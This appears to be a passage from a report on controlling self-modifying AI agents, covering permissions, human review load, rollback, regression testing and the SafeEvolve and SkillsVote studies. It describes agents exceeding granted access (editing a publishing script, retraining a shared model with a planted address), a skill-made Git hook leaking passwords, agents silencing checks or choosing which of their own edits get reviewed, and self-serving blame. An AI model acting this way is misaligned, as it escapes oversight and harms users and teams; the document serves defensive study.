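Suppose the release-notes agent can write only to its drafts and to the script that fetches changes. Every night, a separate job runs that script from an account that can publish to the company's website. The agent could edit the script to publish a page, so the website is in W by the second step. The team might believe it had given the agent access to only two harmless things.

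EvoAgent's skills have a milder form of this property. When the system loads a skill, it makes available any plugins the skill names, so someone who confirms a skill may also be changing which tools the agent can use. This effect is small because a skill can't add new tools or change the model. It was large in Irregular's experiment because every service that ran on the shared model followed whatever the agent had trained into it.

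A wider write scope can produce better agents, which is an argument against keeping so much out of their reach. The Decoder's *Meta's hyperagents improve at tasks and improve at improving* describes agents that can rewrite the procedure by which they improve themselves. Without manual adjustment, the original Darwin Gödel Machine, whose procedure was fixed, scored close to zero on tasks outside programming. The new agents' test score for predicting whether a conference would accept a paper rose from 0 to 0.710, compared with 0.630 for an established method.

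This is a good reason to let some agents edit how they propose changes, but not to let them edit how those changes are judged. Even in the hyperagent system, the outer process that creates variants and keeps successful ones in an archive stayed the same. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* similarly divides the software around the model into a harness, which the system may change, and a separate layer for the loop controller. Permission to change "the harness" is too broad, because the term covers both the parts that help the agent work and the parts that restrain it.

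Chen and colleagues see the greatest safety concern in closed loops that also modify their own evaluators. They found few such systems, because in nearly all the work they surveyed a person still audits the results.

### Instructions and enforcement

A team can use written instructions or software to limit what an agent may change, but the two limits may not match. For example, OpenAI's sample prompt for Codex allows changes only to personal skills, which rules out editing a shared skill in the working folder, but workspace-write mode lets Codex edit it.

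Software can also enforce a boundary in the wrong place. In an earlier release of EvoAgent, only the front end, the part of the program that the user sees, required confirmation of skills extracted from past sessions. With such a design, another program could skip the confirmation by sending a change straight to the server. The current release enforces the rule on the server, and 55 automated tests cover this workflow, including some that attempt actions that should fail, such as applying an outdated proposal. Zhang and colleagues state that the tests check the mechanism and do not measure its effect on the assistant's work.

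Software enforcement is dependable but crude. It usually restricts access to particular locations regardless of the agent's purpose, so whoever writes the rules has to anticipate each way the agent could make a forbidden change. Making the weights folder read-only would have stopped Irregular's agent from overwriting the model. But the agent could still have trained a copy in another folder and changed the deployment setting to load that copy, so the setting would need protection too.

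An instruction can cover ways of making a change that nobody anticipated. For example, "Ask before you change anything that another team uses" applies even to a script that was left out of the permissions. The instruction fails if the model misjudges who uses the script, or gives more weight to finishing the task than to asking. The reasonable division is to enforce in software every row of the table in which the agent has no right to commit, and to use instructions to guide its judgement in the remaining rows.

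When the harness refuses a write, it should also give the agent a legitimate way to proceed, such as instructions for filing a proposal. An agent that can't edit the link check can then report the fault and finish the rest of the notes, whereas an agent that receives only an error message may try another way to silence the warnings.

### When people have too much to approve

Most changes in the table need review by a person, whose time is limited. The release-notes agent might propose one skill edit a week, which an editor can easily read. A company with 50 agents that each propose four edits a day has 200 edits to review daily. If a careful review takes three minutes on average, that is ten hours of work a day.

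Suppose an agent proposes 200 edits a day, and its one reviewer has an hour to check them. That is enough time to read 20 carefully and catch 80 percent of the bad ones among them. If the reviewer approves the other 180 unread, he or she catches only 8 percent of all the bad edits, yet the record shows that a person approved every change. Refusing the 180 would be safer but would also discard the good ones.

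The usual reply is to keep human approval for changes that affect many later tasks. Suppose 10 of the 200 edits are to instruction files and tests, take six minutes each to review, and affect 500 later tasks each. The other 190 affect 10 tasks each, so the 10 account for 5,000 of the 6,900 tasks affected. If every edit is equally likely to be bad, and a bad one does the same harm in each task, an hour spent reviewing those 10 prevents 58 percent of the harm (80 percent of 5,000 out of 6,900), compared with 8 percent for an hour spent on randomly chosen edits.

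The reply is right about where an hour of review does the most good, but harm doesn't depend only on reach. In the study by Mao and colleagues, the Git hook that sent passwords to an outside address came from a skill that few tasks would ever load, yet one use was enough to do serious damage. A policy based on reach alone would have let that skill through without review.

The harness can catch some of these cases by sending a person any edit, wherever it occurs, that contains a warning sign such as a new outside address, a newly named plugin, or the removal of a line that the team has marked as a safety step. These checks are simple text comparisons, so they would not catch the instruction to leave out configuration changes, which contains nothing suspicious and needs a test on past change lists.

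Such a policy also depends on who sorts the changes. The Decoder's *Chinese AI model MiniMax M2.7 reportedly helped develop itself* reports MiniMax's claim that its researchers step in only for critical decisions when an agent built with the model helps with their daily work. In a separate experiment, the model improved another model's coding performance over more than 100 rounds and decided on its own which changes to keep. If an agent also decides which of its changes are critical, it controls when anyone checks its work. A fixed rule based on the file and the warning signs avoids this, provided the agent cannot edit the rule.

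Random checks can cover part of what remains. If the reviewer checks 5 percent of the 190 ordinary edits made each day, that means reading nine or ten, which takes about half an hour. A single bad edit would probably be missed. But if an agent repeats the same kind of mistake in 40 edits, the chance that the reviewer sees at least one of them is 1 − 0.95^40, or 87 percent.

A team can also limit the number of proposals to what its reviewers can read. Salesforce's process for revising its skill generator caps the size of each edit and waits while an earlier one is under review. EvoAgent limits how many proposals can be pending for each user and lets old ones expire. With such a cap, the agent discards some useful lessons. The loss is probably small for skills, since those that models write for themselves bring little or no benefit on average.

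Changes to a shared model's weights have the widest reach and are the hardest to approve well. An editor can read a new line in a skill and picture its effect, but nobody can do that with altered weights. Irregular warns that the full effects of such training are difficult to determine, and a test of kelp queries would not have revealed the planted address in its experiment. The owner of a shared model therefore has to base approval on tests that other people chose and that cover every service using the model, and has to refuse the new version if those tests don't exist.

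## Finding and undoing a bad change

Some bad changes pass every test and get the right person's approval. The release-notes agent's rule to leave out configuration changes could pass and be approved if none of the change lists in the test contained an important configuration change. Once the fault appears, the team has to find the edit, undo it and deal with the damage it has done.

### What it takes to go back

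A team can undo a bad change only if the harness saved the earlier version. *SkillsVote* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that backs up a skill before every edit. According to Mao and colleagues, AutoSkill saves a snapshot whenever it merges a new lesson into a skill. EvoAgent keeps one previous version, so a user can undo a mistake they spot at once but not one made several edits ago.

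The team also has to know which version to restore, so the record of each run should name the exact version of everything the agent used, including the skill, the script, the instruction file and the model. Lineage connects those versions to the edits that produced them. The team should restore a known good state, meaning a set of versions that passed its tests together. If it restores March's skill but keeps October's script, it gets a combination that nobody has tested.

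Suppose the notes for week 40 omit a removed option, and the skill that produced them is 16 edits past its last known good version. The team can replay week 40 by giving the agent the same change list and the skill version from halfway through those edits. If the new notes include the removal, a later edit introduced the fault. Otherwise, that edit or an earlier one did. Each replay halves the range, so four replays find the bad edit among the 16, provided the fault stayed in every version after it entered. An agent's results vary from run to run, so the team would have to repeat each replay a few times. The team can then use the run records to list all the notes that faulty versions produced.

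Going back to the version before the bad edit also discards every good edit that followed it. Undoing only the bad edit keeps the later ones, but it creates a new version that needs testing. Both methods require the saved versions and run records to be stored where the agent can't change them, or it could overwrite the only good copy.

### Undoing a file and undoing its effects

Restoring a file changes only what the agent does next. In Mao and colleagues' experiment, the agent wrote a Git hook that sent passwords to an outside address. Deleting the saved skill would have prevented more such hooks, but it would not have removed the one already in the project or retrieved the passwords. In a real company, someone would have had to delete the hook and replace every password it had sent.

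A team can correct some effects more fully than others. An editor can fix a published page, although some readers will already have acted on it. Nobody can unsend a message, so the best remedy is to send a correction. Restoring the accounting agent's instructions would not have repaired the transactions it had disrupted.

A bad skill can also affect other assets. The agent may have copied a passage into another skill, saved a memory note about a result the bad skill produced, or adjusted a test to accept that result. To find these assets, the team starts from the faulty version, lists everything the agent made from it or while using it, and repeats the search for each item on the list. Not everything on the list will be faulty, so it makes sense to suspend these assets and test them before deleting any. The search also won't find copies in other people's repositories. And if a developer has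 trained a model on runs that used the skill, they can reliably remove what the model learned from them only by returning to earlier weights.

### Why a slow decline escapes notice

If a gate compares each version only with the one before, small losses can build up, a problem called bio-creep. Ten edits that each lower a skill's success rate by 2 points, for example, would take it from 90 percent to 70. To prevent this, the harness can keep one known good version as a fixed reference and reject any new version that scores more than, say, 5 points below it. The harness would then reject the third edit, which would bring the skill to 84 percent.

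The team should rerun the reference version for each comparison, because an old score may reflect an older model or easier tasks. If the skill improves, the team should also replace the reference with the better version. Otherwise a skill that has reached 96 percent could fall back to 85 and still pass. But a person should decide on each replacement, because if every accepted version automatically became the reference, each version would again be compared only with the one before it.

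The gate in Skill-V could miss this kind of decline. Ma and colleagues test each revision on a store of past runs, but the store has a fixed capacity, so the earliest runs may no longer be in it.

Small losses are also hard to measure. To compare success rates p₁ and p₂ on separate sets of tasks, each version needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

tasks. The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5 percent, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real fall at 80 percent.

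| Fall in success rate | Independent tasks needed per version |
|---|---|
| 90% to 88% | about 3,800 |
| 90% to 85% | about 680 |
| 90% to 70% | about 60 |

The release-notes agent writes about 50 sets of notes a year, so 680 would take more than 13 years. With 50 tasks per version, a team has only about a 12 percent chance of detecting a fall from 90 to 85 percent. The table gives another reason to use a fixed reference. Detecting one 2-point loss takes thousands of tasks, but detecting the combined loss after ten such losses takes only about 60 tasks per version.

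A paired test, in which both versions attempt the same tasks, can need fewer. As with the e-value, ties don't count. If D is the share of tasks on which the versions disagree and δ is the difference between their success rates, the test needs roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × D / δ²

tasks. Suppose only the old version succeeds on 7 percent of tasks and only the new one on 2 percent. D is then 0.09 and δ is 0.05, so about 280 tasks are enough. The saving comes from removing differences in difficulty between tasks, which would otherwise add noise to both scores. But if the two versions' results on a task were unrelated, D would be 0.22 and the test would need about 690 tasks. An agent whose results vary a lot between identical runs therefore gains little from pairing.

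An average can also rise while part of the work gets worse. When Liu and colleagues let GPT-5.2 build up a skill library during a benchmark of command-line tasks, its overall score rose from 51.1 to 53.7 percent, but its score on the hard tasks fell from 40.7 to 34.0 percent. Rare harm is even harder to detect. If an edit makes the agent leak a password in one task out of 100, a test of 50 tasks has about a 60 percent chance of including no leak.

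### SafeEvolve, step by step

Because tests miss so much, it helps to keep checking skills after they enter the library. Mao and colleagues built SafeEvolve to do this around any existing method of writing skills:

1. The agent's usual method proposes a new or revised skill.
2. A critic reads the proposal along with its lineage, gives it a risk score from 0 to 1 and marks the unsafe passages.
3. A deleter cuts those passages or narrows a rule that is too broad. It may not add anything. The critic scores the result again, and the harness allows up to two such rounds.
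4. The repaired skill replaces the proposal if it still loads and has a lower risk score. Otherwise the original proposal enters the library with its score attached.
5. When a later task calls for a skill, the harness ranks the candidates by their estimated usefulness and their risk.
6. After the task, the harness updates the usefulness estimates. If the task caused harm, it adds a mark against every skill the agent retrieved.
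7. The harness retires a skill that has two marks, a risk score of at least 0.6 or a record of low usefulness. It keeps no more than 32 skills active.

Because the deleter can only cut or narrow rules, it is less likely to introduce a new fault, but it can't restore a lost safety step. If the agent had dropped the instruction to ask an editor before describing a security flaw, the team would need an earlier version to restore it. The marks in step 6 also depend on someone or something recognising the harm, which is easier in an experiment than in a company where nobody has yet noticed the leak.

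Mao and colleagues tested SafeEvolve with the agent OpenClaw and two skill-writing methods, AutoSkill and EvoSkill, on their benchmark of malicious and harmless tasks. In the new session at the end, harm fell from 21.3 percent (32 of 150 tasks) to 4.0 percent (6 tasks), but useful work also fell, from 53.3 to 40.7 percent. The abstract leaves out this loss and instead reports that useful work during learning stayed within 0.4 points. The guarded library was still better than none, since OpenClaw without saved skills completed 24.0 percent of the new session's tasks, according to the second judge. SafeEvolve did little to stop the agent from obeying malicious requests. The agent carried out 66.0 percent of them with the guard and 70.4 percent without it.

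A variant called SafeEvolve-UP is designed to keep more of the useful work. The harness accepts a repaired skill only if it also does well enough on a small set of harmless tasks. If it doesn't, the harness puts the original into soft quarantine, which it can later lift. As a skill gathers marks, the harness first ranks it lower, then quarantines it, and finally retires it permanently. With this variant, harm was 5.3 percent and useful work was 52.0 percent.

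The researchers also removed parts of the basic version one at a time. Without retirement for unsafe skills, useful work rose to 60.7 percent and harm to 5.3 percent. Retirement therefore prevented two harmful tasks and 30 useful ones. That may be worthwhile if each harmful task leaks a password. However, the version without retirement did at least as well as SafeEvolve-UP on both measures. Without retirement, the agent also retrieved unsafe skills twice as often, in 17.3 percent of tasks.

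Removing the deleter raised harm from 6 tasks to 11. Harm rose from 5 tasks to 11 with AutoSkill and fell from 1 to 0 with EvoSkill. The deleter had made only three repairs with EvoSkill, so removing it could make little difference there. Removing the marks from step 6 left harm in the new session at 4.0 percent but raised harm on harmless tasks during learning from 4.4 to 8.2 percent.

### How SafeEvolve compares with simpler guards

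The same test included two existing security tools for OpenClaw. SecureClaw audits the installation and tightens it according to fixed rules. ClawKeeper adds safety skills, plugins and a separate program that watches the agent. The researchers also built a usefulness-only control, which manages the library at the same points as SafeEvolve but has no information about safety and makes no repairs. These are the results for the new session:

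| Guard | Retrieved an unsafe skill | Caused harm | Did useful work |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3% | 21.3% | 53.3% |
| Usefulness-only control | 30.7% | 8.0% | 72.0% |
| ClawKeeper | 25.3% | 7.3% | 59.3% |
| SecureClaw | 24.7% | 4.7% | 60.0% |
| SafeEvolve-UP | 11.3% | 5.3% | 52.0% |
| SafeEvolve | 8.7% | 4.0% | 40.7% |

SecureClaw allowed one fewer harmful task out of 150 than SafeEvolve-UP and completed 12 more useful ones, but both differences could be chance. Compared with the basic SafeEvolve, SecureClaw allowed one more harmful task and completed 29 more useful ones, and the difference in useful tasks is hard to attribute to chance. The paper's separate table on the trade-off between safety and usefulness omits both existing tools.

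SafeEvolve's advantage is a cleaner library. With SecureClaw, the agent still retrieved an unsafe skill in about a quarter of tasks, though it usually did no harm with it. That might change with a different model or a gap in the rules, whereas a skill that is no longer in use can't cause harm. A team could use both guards, since SecureClaw hardens the agent's surroundings and SafeEvolve cleans its library, but Mao and colleagues did not test them together.

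The results also depend heavily on how the agent writes its skills. With EvoSkill, every guard cut harm from 21 of 75 tasks to two or fewer, and the usefulness-only control cut it to zero. With AutoSkill, harm occurred in 11 tasks without a guard, 12 with the control, 7 with SecureClaw and 5 with SafeEvolve. Only the AutoSkill results therefore provide evidence that SafeEvolve's safety checks reduce harm more than a usefulness check alone, and the fall from 11 tasks to 5 could be chance.

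### Finding the asset responsible

SafeEvolve's marks are a crude way to identify faulty skills. AutoSkill can retrieve five skills for one task, so two harmful tasks could lead to the faulty skill being retired along with four that didn't contribute to the harm. This may partly explain why useful work fell so much. Ma and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem in their own system, where the outcome of a run does not establish which skill caused it.

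Liu and colleagues address this by splitting each run into subtasks. A subtask has one goal, one main source of evidence about its result and at most one associated skill. For each subtask, the system records:

- whether the evidence is feedback from the environment, such as a test, or a person's judgement, or whether there is no clear evidence
- whether it succeeded, failed or remains uncertain, and whether the main cause was the skill, the agent or the environment
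- which lines of the skill the agent relied on, and for what
- anything the agent discovered that could help with other tasks

In one example, an agent was following a saved skill for setting up the web server Apache. The usual command for starting services was missing, so the agent used another, and the task succeeded. The record showed which lines of the skill the agent had followed and that the workaround was the agent's own. The system then added the workaround to the skill. A maintainer who later found a fault in one of the lines the agent had followed could use the records to identify the subtasks that had depended on it.

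The weakness is that the agent that did the task also assigns responsibility for the result. The harness resumes that agent's session to keep the context and asks it to explain what happened. Khullar and colleagues found that models judge their own actions more generously in the original session, so an agent might blame the environment for its own mistake. During normal use, the agent also sees only how many tests passed and failed. A stronger check on a suspect skill is to repeat the task without it, as Mao and colleagues did with the Git hook.

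SkillsVote also makes little use of negative findings. When it attributes a failure to a skill, it records that finding but does not repair or withdraw the skill, because only successful subtasks can lead to an edit. SafeEvolve does act on harm, but it does not identify which retrieved skill caused it. A harness could combine the two approaches by marking only the skills whose instructions the agent had followed.

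Liu and colleagues compared their system, SkillsVote, with one that turned finished runs into skills without assigning responsibility. Across three models and two benchmarks, SkillsVote did better in five of the six comparisons and tied in the other. Its gains over an agent without skills were small, from 0.9 to 2.7 points. The researchers measured task scores, not how often SkillsVote assigned responsibility correctly.

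### When an easy undo justifies weaker evidence

If a team can restore a skill in seconds, it may seem wasteful to demand much evidence before each edit. A simple estimate of the expected loss shows when that is true:

expected loss = p × (n·h + r)

Here p is the chance that the edit is bad, n is the number of tasks the agent does with it before someone undoes it, h is the average damage per task, including any clean-up, and r is the effort needed to restore the old version. Saving versions lowers r but doesn't directly affect n or h.

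Suppose an edit changes the order of sections in the release notes. If the new order is worse, the editor notices the next Friday and spends ten minutes fixing it. If it is better, it saves the editor five minutes a week, or about 250 minutes a year. Even if only one such edit in five is good, accepting an edit brings an average gain of 50 minutes and an average loss of 8, so it makes sense to try the edit without much testing.

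The instruction to leave out configuration changes is just as easy to delete, but months may pass before anyone notices what is missing, and by then users' systems may have stopped working. The Git hook is worse because it sends the passwords out the first time it runs. So a change that is easy to undo can be accepted on weaker evidence only when someone is likely to notice a fault soon and can repair any damage it has done by then.

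A team can often limit how many tasks a bad edit affects or how much damage it does in each one. It can let a new version of a skill write only drafts for the first month, hold outgoing messages for an hour before sending them, or make an edit expire after four weeks unless the editor renews it. With any of these limits in place, the team can start a trial of the edit with less evidence than it would need to make the edit permanent.

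Accepting many weakly tested edits makes the effect of each one harder to trace. If ten take effect in the same week and results get worse, the team doesn't know which one to undo, and two of them may be harmful only in combination. Trying one edit at a time slows learning but makes the cause of a problem easier to find. This is a reason to accept fewer edits at once even if the team has no error budget.

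Edits to tests, run records and saved versions need strong evidence, even though these are only files. A bad edit to one of them can stop people from noticing that anything is wrong, so it can affect any number of tasks. If the agent deletes the link check, a maintainer can restore it in a minute, but only after someone realises that the warnings stopped because the check was gone.
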